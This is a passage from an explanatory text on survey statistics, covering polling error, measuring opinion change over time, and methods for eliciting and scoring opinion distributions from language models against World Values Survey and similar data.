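Elections are one of the few occasions when pollsters learn the true figure. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls, all from the last three weeks of the campaigns, with the results of 608 US state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. The polls' typical error was 3.5 points, about twice what their stated margins implied. Their 95% intervals contained the result for 88% of presidential polls, 74% of polls for governor and 73% of Senate polls.

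Some of this was avoidable, because most pollsters ignored their own weights when they calculated the margin. Accounting for the weights would have raised the standard error of some leading polls by about 30%, equivalent to a design effect of 1.7. But polls of the same election also tended to miss in the same direction, by about 2 points on average, and more interviews or more polls of the same kind would not have removed this shared error.

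Adding the variances of sampling error and bias makes more sense than doubling every margin, because bias doesn't depend on sample size. A reader raised this objection to doubling in a discussion under *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, and Andrew Gelman, who co-wrote the election study, agreed that doubling is problematic as a general rule. If the running example had a typical bias of 2 points, its margin would be 1.96 × √(1.76² + 2²), or 5.2 points. With ten times as many respondents, it would still be 4.1 points, while doubling would give 2.2.

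The 2-point figure comes from American elections, where pollsters also have to guess who will vote. There is no good reason to expect the same figure for a question about God asked in Lebanon, so a builder should describe these errors in the comparability notes rather than add them to the sampling margin.

**Coverage.** The World Values Survey team in Lebanon drew its sample from a list of 810,000 of the country's 877,000 households. The missing households were in the southern suburbs of Beirut and the former security zone in the south. If 46% of people on the list agreed with a statement, the national figure could be anywhere from 42.5% to 50.1%, depending on how the missing 7.6% would answer (assuming that households are of similar size). The extremes are unlikely, but residents of those two areas may well differ from other Lebanese.

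Non-response bias equals the non-response rate multiplied by the difference between respondents and non-respondents, so it does not depend on sample size. Moreno's team reported a refusal rate of 58% and a margin of error of 2.6 points. If the people who refused differed from the respondents by 5 points, the bias would be 2.9 points, which is more than the stated margin.

Weighting helps when some groups respond less than others, but not when the people who respond within a group, such as graduates, differ from those who don't. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, calculated how large the error could be if pollsters assumed nothing about non-respondents. For a New York Times/Siena College poll in which 1,532 of more than 113,000 voters took part, their formula gives a total margin of about 49 points, compared with the 2.8 the newspaper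 stated. Actual election polls are much more accurate than that worst case, so the assumption that respondents resemble everyone else must often be roughly right, though the poll's own data can't be used to confirm it.

Translation can slightly change what a question means. This shifts the answers of everyone who hears that version, so it looks like a cultural difference. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues count such misunderstandings as a separate kind of survey error. Back-translation and pilot interviews can catch the worst cases, and a builder can at least record which language each respondent used.

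**Hidden views.** Under an authoritarian government, people may suspect that an interviewer who comes to the door and asks about the country's leaders is an official. Those who disapprove may say that they approve, or choose "don't know" because openly refusing to answer would also look suspicious. If 46% of adults supported a government and a tenth of the others pretended to, the survey would show 51.4% support, a false majority. Interviewing more people would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. Fear can also rise or fall between waves, which changes the reported shares even when opinion has not changed.

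Researchers can reduce this problem with a list experiment. They give half the sample a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus the sensitive one, and ask only how many statements each person agrees with. The difference between the two averages estimates support for the sensitive statement, and no individual reveals a view. This estimate is less precise than one from a direct question. With 600 people in each half and counts that have a standard deviation of about 1, the margin of error is around 11 points. The method also gives a single share instead of the full distribution. For politically dangerous questions, a builder may have to publish the shares only as "what people told interviewers".

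### Country, social group or perceived norm

A builder with a limited number of interviews must also decide whether to make a target for the country or for groups within it. The European Social Survey study by Wightman and colleagues is the best recent evidence on this, though its scores measure how closely a model matched each respondent rather than the respondent's answers.

Country alone explained 7% of the variation for Mistral Large, 28% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15 and 22% for the other eight models. Adding fifteen social characteristics raised the figure to between 28 and 43%. Differences in social make-up accounted for little of the gaps between countries. Reweighting every country to the same mix of education, religion and other characteristics reduced the spread of country averages for Claude Opus 4.6 only from 0.0315 to 0.0294. On the 21 questions about abstract personal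 values, though, country explained much less of the variation for most models.

This favours the country as the basic unit for political and social questions, but makes it less convincing for abstract values. The scores can't show whether the country is the right unit, because two people who differ from a model in opposite directions can have the same score. A builder should compare the groups' actual answers to each question and split the target where the differences are clearly larger than the margins of error. Wightman and colleagues left out combinations of country and group with fewer than 30 respondents. Thirty respondents may be enough for a score averaged over dozens of questions, but on a single question the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, even without a design effect.

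Researchers can survey people about their compatriots' views as well as their own. Yao and colleagues did this for Re³Culture, a dataset with 924 participants from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Each participant completed two values questionnaires twice, once for themselves and once for most people in their culture. They also answered concrete questions from both points of view, with instructions not to blend them. The personal and perceived profiles were similar but not the same.

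Personal and perceived views need separate targets. If everyone in the invented country correctly believed that most people disagree with the statement, a survey of perceived views could show 100% disagreement even though 46% of people there agree. The spread of perceived answers measures how much people's perceptions of the country differ, and is a poor guide to how divided the country is. Yao and colleagues add that perceptions may lag behind changes in personal values.

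Re³Culture is more useful as evidence that the distinction between personal and perceived answers matters than as a source of national shares. Its recruiters sought a broad mix of people and did not try to match each population exactly. Reviewers also sent back answers about the culture that reflected only a very small minority's view, so the perceived distribution underrepresents rare views. They flagged participants whose personal and perceived answers to the concrete questions were too often alike. This rule, which did not apply to the questionnaires, may account for part of the gap on the concrete questions.

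When Yao and colleagues asked language models to play members of these cultures, the models' answers were closer to the perceived views than to the personal ones in nearly every culture. A target that mixed the two would therefore make these models look better at representing people's own views than they are.

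## Adding the direction of change

In the running example, agreement rose from 40% in 2012 to 46% in 2018. Suppose the earlier survey also had an effective sample size of 800, which gives the 40% a standard error of 1.73 points. Each wave drew a fresh sample, so the two errors are independent and their variances add:

SE(change) = √(1.73² + 1.76²) = 2.47 points

The 95% interval for the rise is 6 ± 4.8, or about 1 to 11 points. Multiplying by 10/6 gives a rate of 2 to 18 points a decade. Agreement very probably rose, but a target that gave only the central figure of 10 points a decade would greatly overstate how precisely the rate is known.

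It is safer to estimate the difference between the two waves than to use the common shortcut of checking whether their intervals overlap. The intervals here do overlap (36.6–43.4% and 42.5–49.5%), so a builder using the shortcut would wrongly conclude that the surveys show no change. A builder who has stored bootstrap or Dirichlet draws can subtract a random 2012 draw from a random 2018 draw a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval for the difference. If interviewers went back to the same wards and villages, some of the error cancels and the real margin is a little smaller.

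### Reversals and false trends

Two survey waves can only give a straight-line trend. Agreement could have climbed to 52% by 2015 and then started to fall, and the 2012 and 2018 results would be the same as if it had changed steadily.

A third wave may still not show whether opinion has reversed. Suppose a 2024 survey of the same size finds 43% agreement. The fall since 2018 would be 3 ± 4.9 points, so opinion may have reversed or only levelled off. An overestimate in 2018 would produce the same pattern, because it would exaggerate both the rise before it and the fall after it. Agreement would have to drop to about 41% before the fall exceeded its margin of error. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, even three or four waves per country were not enough to determine the shape of the path for 20 of the 40 countries.

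Testing many questions also produces false trends. If a builder tests 40 questions on which opinion has not changed, two of the intervals will exclude zero on average, and the chance of at least one false trend is 87% (assuming independent errors). Real trends are also exaggerated when they are detected. With these sample sizes, a measured change must reach 4.8 points for its interval to exclude zero, so a true change of 2 points is detected only if the surveys overstate it by a factor of at least 2.4.

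The strictest remedy is to divide the 5% error rate by the number of questions. For 40 questions, this widens the margin from 1.96 to 3.23 standard errors, and the rise in the running example becomes 6 ± 8 points. The wider margin makes real trends harder to detect. A builder can also publish the change and its margin for every question, including those that barely changed, so that users can see how many questions were searched.

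In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analyzed answers to 40 World Values Survey questions from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They put every question on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far apart the country means were in each wave. The means moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. They moved apart most on whether homosexuality is justifiable, where the standard deviation across countries grew by 141%.

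The trends for single questions were not corrected for multiple comparisons, so they deserve some caution. The overall finding rests on one test across all the questions, and it held when the sample was restricted to countries that had taken part in at least three, four or five waves. But the divergence has slowed. Among 33 countries with data from all three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s and did not change significantly after that.

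These results show the risk of using the world average trend for an individual country. Between each country's first and last surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

### When the mean stays still

Jackson and Medvedev also looked at disagreement within countries and found no general trend: it rose in some and fell in others. A target that records only means would miss these changes. For example, if the shares choosing each of four responses in a country go from 15, 35, 35 and 15% to 25% each, the mean stays at 2.5 and agreement stays at 50%, but the share of people with strong views rises from 30% to 50%. With an effective sample of 800 per wave, the margin of error on that 20-point rise is 4.7 points.

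To catch this, the target should record the change in every option:

| Invented data | 2012 | 2018 | Change | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 15% | 20% | +5 | ±3.7 |
| Agree | 25% | 26% | +1 | ±4.3 |
| Disagree | 35% | 29% | −6 | ±4.6 |
| Disagree strongly | 25% | 25% | 0 | ±4.2 |
| Both strong answers | 40% | 45% | +5 | ±4.8 |

Among the four options, only the changes in "agree strongly" and "disagree" exceed their margins. The evidence that strong views as a whole became more common is weak, because the interval for the increase starts at 0.2 points. The standard deviation of the answers, which rose from 1.00 to 1.07, is less informative than the changes in each option because it doesn't show that only one end of the scale grew.

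### Checking that the waves are comparable

All these margins assume that nothing except opinion changed between the surveys. Often something did.

When the World Values Survey repeats a question in a country, it reuses the earlier translation to keep the answers comparable over time, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025).

**Answer options.** The same survey asks people to pick up to five qualities that children should learn at home, from a list of ten in waves 4 to 6 and eleven in wave 7. If everyone picked five at random, the extra option alone would lower each quality's share from 50 to about 45%. Jackson and Medvedev report that the share of Canadians choosing responsibility fell from 53 to 47% over about two decades. The longer list might explain much of that fall, but not the rise in Hong Kong from 19 to 52%.

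Earlier questions in a survey affect later answers. People who have just answered five questions about corruption, for example, may report less trust in their government. A builder should therefore compare the question, the material around it and the order of the answer options across the two questionnaires.

The General Social Survey (GSS), which has tracked American opinion since 1972, changed its interview method in 2021 because of the pandemic. Its response rate that year was 17%, compared with an average of 72%. A trend that ends in 2021 may therefore partly reflect changes in who responded and how they were interviewed.

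Switching between survey organisations is riskier still. Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, matched GSS questions with other national polls that asked the same thing in the same year. Across 579 pairs, the results differed by 11 points on average. Some of that gap probably comes from loose matches, since a language model judged whether two questions were equivalent. But even half the gap could produce nearly all of the rise in the running example.

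If an earlier survey over-represented urban areas and a later one sampled the whole country, the country would appear to have moved towards the views of its rural residents. The codebooks for Pew's 2002 and 2005 Global Attitudes surveys list nineteen national samples as biased towards urban areas. Tai, Hu and Solt (2024) removed all nineteen from their data in a correction to *Democracy, Public Support, and Measurement Uncertainty*.

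**Missing questions.** Questions missing from some years mostly affect targets that average several questions. *Estimating dynamic latent opinion*, a tutorial for the statistical software Stan, lists two results on support for democracy in Albania in 1998, which average 91.5%. For 2002 it lists the same two questions and two tougher ones, and the four average 83.9%. The average fell by almost 8 points, but support on the two questions asked both times fell by only about 1.

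*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* avoided this by using the same questions in all of a country's survey waves. It kept a question only if more than half of the respondents had answered it in every wave, so nine of the 40 countries lost at least one component of their score. Excluding those countries would have biased the sample, because the gaps were concentrated on sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies.

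If a check fails, the builder can leave the change field empty or measure the break. To measure it, the pollster gives the old version to half of a new sample and the new version to the other half, then subtracts the difference from the trend. This correction adds its own error, which would widen the margin on the running example's rise from 4.8 to 8.4 points with an effective sample size of 400 in each half. That margin would be too wide to show that agreement rose.

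### Yearly estimates from irregular surveys

Many countries have no two comparable surveys on a subject, only scattered related questions from different organisations. *Estimating Smooth Country–Year Panels of Public Opinion* (Claassen, 2018) presents a model that combines responses to such questions into one estimate for each country and year. The Stan tutorial applies the model to support for democracy, using surveys from 16 projects. It drops countries with only one year of data, leaving 144 countries between 1988 and 2020.

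The model assumes that each country i has an underlying level of support θ in year t. The expected share of people who give a pro-democracy answer to question k is

η = logit⁻¹(λ_k + δ_ik + γ_k θ_it)

where logit⁻¹ converts any number into a share between 0 and 1. The term λ_k allows for questions that attract more agreement than others, which takes care of the Albanian problem. The term δ_ik lets this vary by country, since a question about military rule means something different where the army has governed. The slope γ_k measures how strongly answers to the question reflect underlying support.

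Claassen also allows for errors beyond sampling error. The true rate for each survey can vary around η, with a parameter φ controlling how tightly, so the number of supportive answers is not treated as a simple random count. At φ = 75, the mean of the tutorial's prior, a survey of 1,000 people carries as much weight as a perfect sample of about 70.

The model links the years with a random walk, in which θ each year equals the previous year's θ plus a random step. This lets it estimate θ for years without a survey, with intervals that widen as the nearest survey gets further away. In a simple version for the running example, where the yearly steps have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the estimate for 2015 is 43% with a margin of 4.3 points. The model would also shrink the rise between 2012 and 2018 from 6 points to about 4, because it treats part of the difference as sampling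 error. This shrinkage is sensible on average, but it understates sudden changes.

Claassen's best model missed held-back survey results by 6 points, and it can't supply a full response distribution because it reduces every answer to support or non-support. The model in Solt's *Modeling Dynamic Comparative Public Opinion* (2020) keeps ordered answers such as "agree" and "agree strongly". Caughey, O'Grady and Warshaw estimated the conservatism of men and women in three age groups, every two years, for 27 European countries. Kołczyńska and Bürkner (2023) compare the random walk with smooth curves for modeling the trend, such as splines and Gaussian processes. With any of these models, the target should mark the years without fieldwork, since the estimates for those years depend heavily on the assumed shape of the trend.

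Dropping the intervals can change what researchers conclude. Claassen treated his yearly estimates as exact in two prominent 2020 studies. One found that public support helps democracies survive, and the other found that support falls when democracy deepens and rises when it erodes. In the original version of *Democracy, Public Support, and Measurement Uncertainty*, Tai, Hu and Solt (2022) reran the analyses with many plausible versions of each estimate, drawn from its interval, and changed nothing else in the models. Neither relationship remained statistically significant. Adding about a third more survey data narrowed the intervals, but the estimated effect of public support on democracy moved closer to zero.

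The 2024 correction fixed two faults besides the urban samples. Tai and colleagues had assumed that people who gave no answer resembled everyone else, and some survey weights had changed the apparent sample sizes, occasionally by a lot. The conclusions stayed the same. They don't prove Claassen wrong, and Tai and colleagues say both of his claims may well be true. But anyone who used his point estimates as a target would have relied on changes that the surveys could not establish.

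### Why opinion moved

Agreement can rise because people change their minds (period change) or because older people who disagreed die and younger people who agree reach adulthood (cohort change, or generational replacement). Suppose a tenth of the adults in the running example died between the waves and an equal number turned 18. If 20% of those who died had agreed and 60% of the new adults agree, replacement adds 0.1 × (60 − 20) = 4 points. The remaining 2 points come from the other nine-tenths, whose agreement rose from 42.2% to 44.4%.

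Whether a trend is likely to continue depends on its cause. Replacement keeps raising agreement as long as newcomers agree more than the people they replace, so it will probably add another 4 points over the next six years. A change of mind after a scandal or a war can stop or reverse within months.

To separate generational replacement from people changing their minds, an analyst compares the answers of people born in the same years across waves. Those born in the 1960s were in their forties and early fifties in 2012 and about six years older in 2018. If their answers barely moved while national agreement rose, replacement is the likelier cause. However, people may also change as they age, and because age is the survey year minus the birth year, no survey can separate the effects of age, period and cohort without an extra assumption. The samples are also small. Even for everyone who was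 an adult in both waves, the change in the example is 2.2 ± 5.1 points. Only a panel, which interviews the same people again, would reveal individual changes that cancel out within a generation.

Researchers sometimes project trends into periods without data. *Cultures and Persons* describes how Welzel did this by extending each country's measured rate of change in emancipative values, which put individual freedom above obedience to the group. Scores made this way can never contain a reversal of the trend. *Emancipating Sexuality* used surveys up to 2008, and a later check found that the general rise continued in the 2011–2014 wave. This supports projecting the direction of change, but not its speed in any one country.

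### When an estimate expires

The random walk also shows how quickly an old survey loses its value. If opinion takes an independent step each year with a standard deviation of τ, the variance of an estimate that is h years old is

SE² + hτ²

With τ = 1.5 points, the margin on the 2018 estimate of 46% grows from 3.5 points when it is new to 6.8 after four years and 9.0 after eight. Agreement in 2026 could therefore be from 37% to 55%.

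To set an expiry date, the builder chooses the largest acceptable margin M and solves for h:

h = ((M / 1.96)² − SE²) / τ²

For a margin of 7 points, the estimate lasts 4.3 years and expires in 2022. A perfect census would have lasted only 5.7 years, so a bigger sample does little to delay expiry. How fast opinion changes matters far more. If τ were 3 points, the estimate would expire after about a year.

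Some statements stay reliable longer than others. "Most people disagree" is reliable only while the margin is below 4 points, because agreement is 4 points short of half. That lasts about six months, while "opinion is divided" stays reliable for many years.

The builder can estimate τ² from earlier waves by squaring the change in each question, subtracting the sampling variance of that change and dividing by the number of years between waves. The running example gives (36 − 6.1)/6 = 5.0, or a τ of 2.2 points, but one pair of waves is far too little to rely on. The builder should average the τ² estimates over many similar questions, including the negative estimates from questions whose answers hardly changed.

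Extending the trend does not postpone the date. If agreement changes by one point a year, it would reach 54% in 2026, with a margin of about 16 points. This margin combines the random steps with the error in the slope, which comes from only two surveys and grows with every year of projection. Without good evidence for the cause of a trend, a target should include the last measured distribution with its date, and the past change separately.

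### Filling missing years with a language model

Kim and Lee (2023, since revised) tried to estimate national opinion on GSS questions in years when the survey had not asked them. About 60% of the questions in their data appear in only one year. They used answers from 68,846 people to 3,699 questions between 1972 and 2021, all reduced to two options. Alpaca-7B, a small open language model, converted the text of each question into numbers. A second network learned a set of numbers for each respondent and each year, and combined these with the question's numbers to predict whether that person would agree. Kim and Lee then used survey weights to turn the individual predictions into an estimate of the national share who would agree.

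To test this, they removed about a tenth of the question-year combinations at a time and predicted them from the rest. The predicted share was within 3 points of the real one in 51% of cases and within 5 points in 74%. For questions left out of the training data for every year, only 17.5% of predictions came within 5 points. The predictions for same-sex marriage, which the GSS data covered only from 2006 to 2018, followed other pollsters' results back to 1992.

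A trend line fitted to each question did about as well overall, with an average error of 3.0 points against the network's 3.8. The network did better on questions asked only twice (4.7 points against 5.5), and it can also handle questions asked once, for which a trend line can't be fitted. It needs interviews from the year being estimated, because it uses respondents' other answers. It can fill a gap in a questionnaire, but it was not tested on a year without a survey. It also understated disagreement within most social groups.

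Later work moved from single shares to whole distributions. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 3,362 questions and cut the distance from human answers by up to 46% compared with earlier methods. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) also trained models to predict distributions, using World Values Survey data, but the predictions still varied less between countries than real answers do. Pew Research Center, which has used AI estimates only experimentally, says studies find that such estimates understate disagreement.

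Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, average predicted answers for a very large census file, then correct that average using the prediction error measured among real respondents. This removes the model's bias and improves precision if the predictions explain some of the variation between people. Across 83 American survey outcomes, conventional statistical predictors increased the effective sample size by 7 to 12%, and language models increased it by less. In the running example, a 12% gain would reduce the margin of error from 3.5 to 3.3 points.

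An old survey is often more accurate than an unaided model. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, the previous wave of a repeated question was as accurate as 286 fresh respondents, while language models not given that wave were as accurate as 18 to 86. Those waves were typically only 12 days apart, but by the random-walk formula, the running example's survey would still be as accurate as about 118 fresh respondents after eight years if τ is 1.5 points. If τ is 3 points, that number falls to about 33, and a good model might do better.

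## Getting a distribution out of a model

To compare a model with the running example's four shares, an evaluator needs four shares from the model. Three common ways of getting them can give very different results for the same model and question. In the table, each prompt first names the population and year (the country's adults in 2018) and gives the statement with its four options, lettered A to D. The prompts differ only in their last instruction, and the outputs are invented.

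| Method | Last instruction | Output | A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Answer with one letter. | Probability of each letter coming next: 0.03, 0.19, 0.72, 0.02 | 3, 20, 75, 2% |
| Sequence | Write 30 letters, each the answer of one randomly chosen adult. | CBADBCCBDACBBDCABCDCBCADBCBDCA | 17, 30, 33, 20% |
| Verbalised distribution | Estimate the percentage who chose each option. | {A: 18%, B: 30%, C: 32%, D: 20%} | 18, 30, 32, 20% |

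A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. For the first method, the evaluator reads off the probabilities of the four letters and divides each by their total, here 0.96. This takes a single call, but some companies don't reveal the probabilities. In that case, an evaluator can ask for a one-letter answer thousands of times and count the results, which estimates the same figures if the model samples from its unaltered probabilities.

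The evaluator counts the letters in the sequence. The verbalised distribution only needs a check that it adds up to 100%.

### Describing a distribution and producing one

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2025) compared the three methods on five models available in 2024. The first test used a biased coin. The prompt stated the coin's probability of heads and asked the model to simulate a flip, so the model had all the information it needed. The token probabilities for heads and tails were still far from the stated odds, while a sequence of 30 flips and a verbalised distribution both came much closer.

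The main test used three datasets:

- **OpinionQA**: 100 contentious questions, with the answers of Democrats, Republicans, men, women, and Black and White Americans.
- **GlobalOpinionQA**: the 100 questions on which countries disagreed most.
- **NYT Book Opinions**: a new dataset in which 346 Americans said how likely they were to read some of 235 books, on a four-point scale.

The prompts either told the model which group to simulate or also gave it five related questions with that group's real answers. Meister and colleagues scored the results by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. For the invented verbalised answer above, the differences from the survey are 2, 4, 3 and 5 points, so the total variation is 7 points, or 0.07. These are the averages over all three datasets and both kinds of prompt:

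| Model | Verbalised | Sequence | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not available |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not available |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

A uniform distribution scored 0.363. All five models beat this baseline when they verbalised a distribution or wrote a sequence, but all three models with available token probabilities did worse than the baseline when scored on those probabilities. An evaluator who used only token probabilities would have concluded that GPT-4 had almost no information about these groups' opinions, although it could describe their answers fairly well.

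Meister and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns a knowledge-to-simulation gap. Part of the gap is sampling error from the length of the sequence, because even 30 random draws from the survey's own shares would score 0.115. If sampling error is independent of the model's other errors, the two combine roughly as the square root of the sum of their squares. GPT-4 would then score about 0.26 if it sampled perfectly from its own verbalised distribution, close to its actual 0.278. Claude 3 Opus would score about 0.25 but scored 0.325, so it was worse at producing the distribution than at describing it, even after allowing for sampling error.

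The token probabilities were mostly too concentrated on one or two options. Temperature scaling can correct this by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. With T = 3, the invented 3, 20, 75 and 2% become 15, 28, 44 and 13%, and the total variation distance from the survey falls from 0.46 to 0.17. In the benchmark, scaling cut GPT-4's score from 0.550 to 0.273 but Llama's only to 0.469. These scores are optimistic because Meister and colleagues chose T using the survey answers they were trying to match.

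Crowd workers who guessed the answers on OpinionQA and the book ratings had an error of 0.250, against 0.204 for GPT-4's verbalised distributions. Meister and colleagues don't find GPT-4's lower error encouraging, because people are poor judges of what other groups think. Each group's distribution for a book also comes from only about 18 ratings, so even a perfect prediction would typically miss by around 0.16 because of sampling noise.

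Verbalised distributions tend to spread answers too evenly, while token probabilities concentrate them too much. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and measured how evenly each method spread the answers, from 0 (all on one option) to 1 (equal shares). Human answers averaged 0.75, token probabilities 0.32 and verbalised distributions 0.85. Such even predictions can look like agreement with a country whose answers happen to be evenly spread.

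On World Values Survey questions, the top answer in the verbalised distribution differed from the most probable letter 37% of the time, averaged over three open models. Developers therefore can't infer from a good verbalised score which answer users will see if they ask for just one. Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the two distributions. Across their six models and three datasets, this described the model's behaviour better, raising agreement on the top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%. It also moved the distribution further from human answers, increasing the total variation distance from 0.288 to 0.338.

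### When the same model gives different answers

How much a model's answers to the same question vary depends on the temperature, which developers can set, so the variation isn't a reliable measure of disagreement within the population. With the token probabilities in the first table, the model would answer "disagree" every time at a temperature of 0, about 75% of the time at 1 and 44% of the time at 3, even though the country is no more or less divided in any of these cases.

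Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, show that the two kinds of variation can differ widely. They gave three models the age, party and four other characteristics of 340 respondents to the 2022 General Social Survey, and asked ten times how each person would answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was almost perfectly consistent from run to run, but it predicted that 34% would disagree that vaccines are safe, when only 4% did.

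GPT-5.4-mini's predictions were the least consistent between runs but varied the least between people, with about a quarter of the variance of the real answers. It never predicted the neutral option, which 26% of respondents chose.

Repeated runs are still useful for checking how stable a model's estimate is. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Ask for the verbalised distribution several times. Keep the survey question's wording, but vary the instruction and the order of the options.
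2. Match the options up again and average their percentages.
3. Report the number of runs and the standard deviation of each share between them.
4. Keep this figure separate from the survey's sampling error.

Suppose five runs put total agreement in the running example at 44, 48, 47, 51 and 45%. The average of 47% indicates that the country is divided. The standard deviation of 2.7 points measures how much the model's results vary between runs. Neither figure changes the survey's own margin of 3.5 points.

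A few runs are enough, because repeats share most of their errors. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* found that averaging two runs of the same model was worth only 1 to 3% more real respondents than one run. If the errors of two equally accurate runs have a correlation of ρ, averaging k runs multiplies their worth by

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

A gain of 1 to 3% from two runs implies a correlation of 0.94 to 0.98, so even unlimited runs would add at most about 6%.

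Querying a second model is also a weak check. When the best model's estimate of a share in that study was off by more than five points, the second-best model's estimate was off in the same direction 93% of the time. The spread between runs or models can therefore be far smaller than the actual error, and only a comparison with survey answers can reveal that error.

### Naming a country

The wording of the prompt matters as well as the form of the output. In July 2026, Wedgwood and colleagues found that models usually came closer to a country's survey results when asked how someone from that country would answer (a forecast) than when asked to answer as if they were from there (a persona). They also measured how far each prompt moved the answers from the model's default, whether or not it improved them.

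Translating the question without naming a country helped only Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only slightly. Naming the country changed the answers more, but much of the change did not bring them closer to those of the country's people. For GPT-5.4, the gain in accuracy was about 4% of the total change when the prompt gave the user's country, 16% when it asked for a persona and 28% when it asked for a forecast. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers changed almost as much under the forecast prompt, but the gain was only 9% of the change.

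GPT-5.4's forecasts improved most for countries whose values differ clearly from its default answers, such as Jordan. The average gain was 0.073, but it was only 0.010 for Great Britain and 0.025 for the United States. Qwen3-235B's forecasts for both countries were worse than its default answers. Models also had trouble with less familiar contrasts between countries. GPT-5.4 roughly reproduced differences in religiosity, but it failed to reproduce China's unusually high trust in institutions and overestimated India's.

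Two details make the forecast results harder to interpret. Gemini had the largest average gain but gave a usable answer to only 79% of the forecast prompts, compared with 96.7% for GPT-5.4. Every English prompt also ended by telling the model to choose the option that "best matches your view" if it was unsure. That instruction doesn't fit a forecast and may have reduced the forecast's advantage.

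Every prompt asked for a single option, so even the best choice in the running example would be 0.30 from the survey on the study's 0-to-1 measure. GPT-5.4's forecasts averaged 0.270 from the survey, so much of the remaining gap may come from the single-option format. The study is a good reason to ask for a forecast, but the advantage of doing so could be larger or smaller when the model gives a full distribution.

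### Giving the model survey evidence

A model can use survey answers it is given as well as what it learned in training. On GlobalOpinionQA, Meister and colleagues found that giving models five related questions with the country's real answers improved their verbalised scores, where lower is better, from 0.275 to 0.208 for Claude 3 Opus and from 0.319 to 0.237 for GPT-4.

Pham, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-based Distributional Alignment for Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a longer procedure:

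1. For each country and World Values Survey question, they store the response distribution and a value profile of the people who chose each option. The profile rates eight traits, which cover secular and emancipative values, as low, medium or high.
2. Given a new question, a search program finds the ten survey questions with the most similar wording and discards any that too few people answered.
3. The language model predicts a value profile for each option of the new question.
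4. The model then predicts the percentages, using the profiles and the retrieved distributions.

They also trained the models to do steps 3 and 4 better by rewarding accurate profiles and distributions. They tested six open models on 2,203 Pew questions from GlobalOpinionQA and on 200 questions released in 2025 about subjects the World Values Survey doesn't cover, such as music and cuisine. They scored the results by Jensen-Shannon divergence, the square of the distance that Wu and colleagues used.

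| Method | Pew questions | New subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| 10,000 sampled answers | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Verbalised distribution | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Evidence and value profiles, untrained | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Evidence and value profiles, trained | 0.16 | 0.23 |

On the new subjects, removing the survey evidence raised the divergence to 0.44, worse than asking for percentages. Keeping the evidence but removing the value profiles gave an average of 0.34 over the six models (the paper prints 0.40, which doesn't match its own figures). That is barely better than no evidence, so answers about religion or work seem of little direct use for predicting answers about music. The method also works less well for some countries. With the trained Qwen3-32B, the divergence was 0.12 for the United States and 0.31 for Vietnam.

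Evidence closer to the question improves a model's estimates much more. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Claude Fable 5.2 was as accurate as 31 respondents on questions from a weekly US poll, and as accurate as about 50 when the prompt included real results for half of the same poll. Results from other pollsters in the same week made almost no difference. For subgroups, the model was as accurate as 27 members of the group, and adding the national answer to the same question raised this to 163.

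An evaluator who puts evidence in the prompt has to disclose it, because the score then measures the model and the evidence together. The evidence must also exclude the answer under test. If the developer already has a survey result for the exact question, the model should quote it instead of predicting it.

### Reporting opinion and simulating respondents

For a model that reports opinion, the verbalised distribution is the best choice when no survey result is available. It produces the percentages a reader needs, it was the most accurate method for all five models in the 2025 benchmark, and it works with models whose token probabilities are unavailable. The prompt should ask for a forecast about a named population and year, and include any closely related survey results. Very small models may need another method. Llama 3 8B, for instance, followed the instruction to verbalise only 40% of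 the time.

Each simulated respondent needs a single answer. Meister and colleagues suggest asking the model for the percentages and using ordinary software to make the random choice. With the 2018 shares, a program would draw a number between 0 and 100 for each respondent and record "agree strongly" below 20, "agree" from 20 to 46, "disagree" from 46 to 75 and "disagree strongly" above that. Over many respondents, the answers will match the model's percentages, even if those percentages are wrong.

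Token probabilities are more useful for auditing a model that will answer opinion questions by choosing one option, since they show how often users would get each option.

When a simulation covers several questions, drawing each answer separately erases the links between them. People who agree with one statement are often more likely to agree with another. A developer can keep some of these links by taking respondents' characteristics from a real survey file and asking the model for a distribution for each type of person. The combined answers then need checking against the survey, because predictions for individuals can improve without the national shares improving, and vice versa. Huang and Lee found that a more formal prompt made Claude Sonnet 4.6 better at matching individuals' answers about their confidence in federal oversight of vaccines, but moved its predicted distribution further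 from the real one.

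## Choosing a distance between a model and a population

Once an evaluator has four shares from the survey and four from the model, they need a single number for how far apart the two sets are. Researchers use several formulas to calculate it, and these can rank the same models differently.

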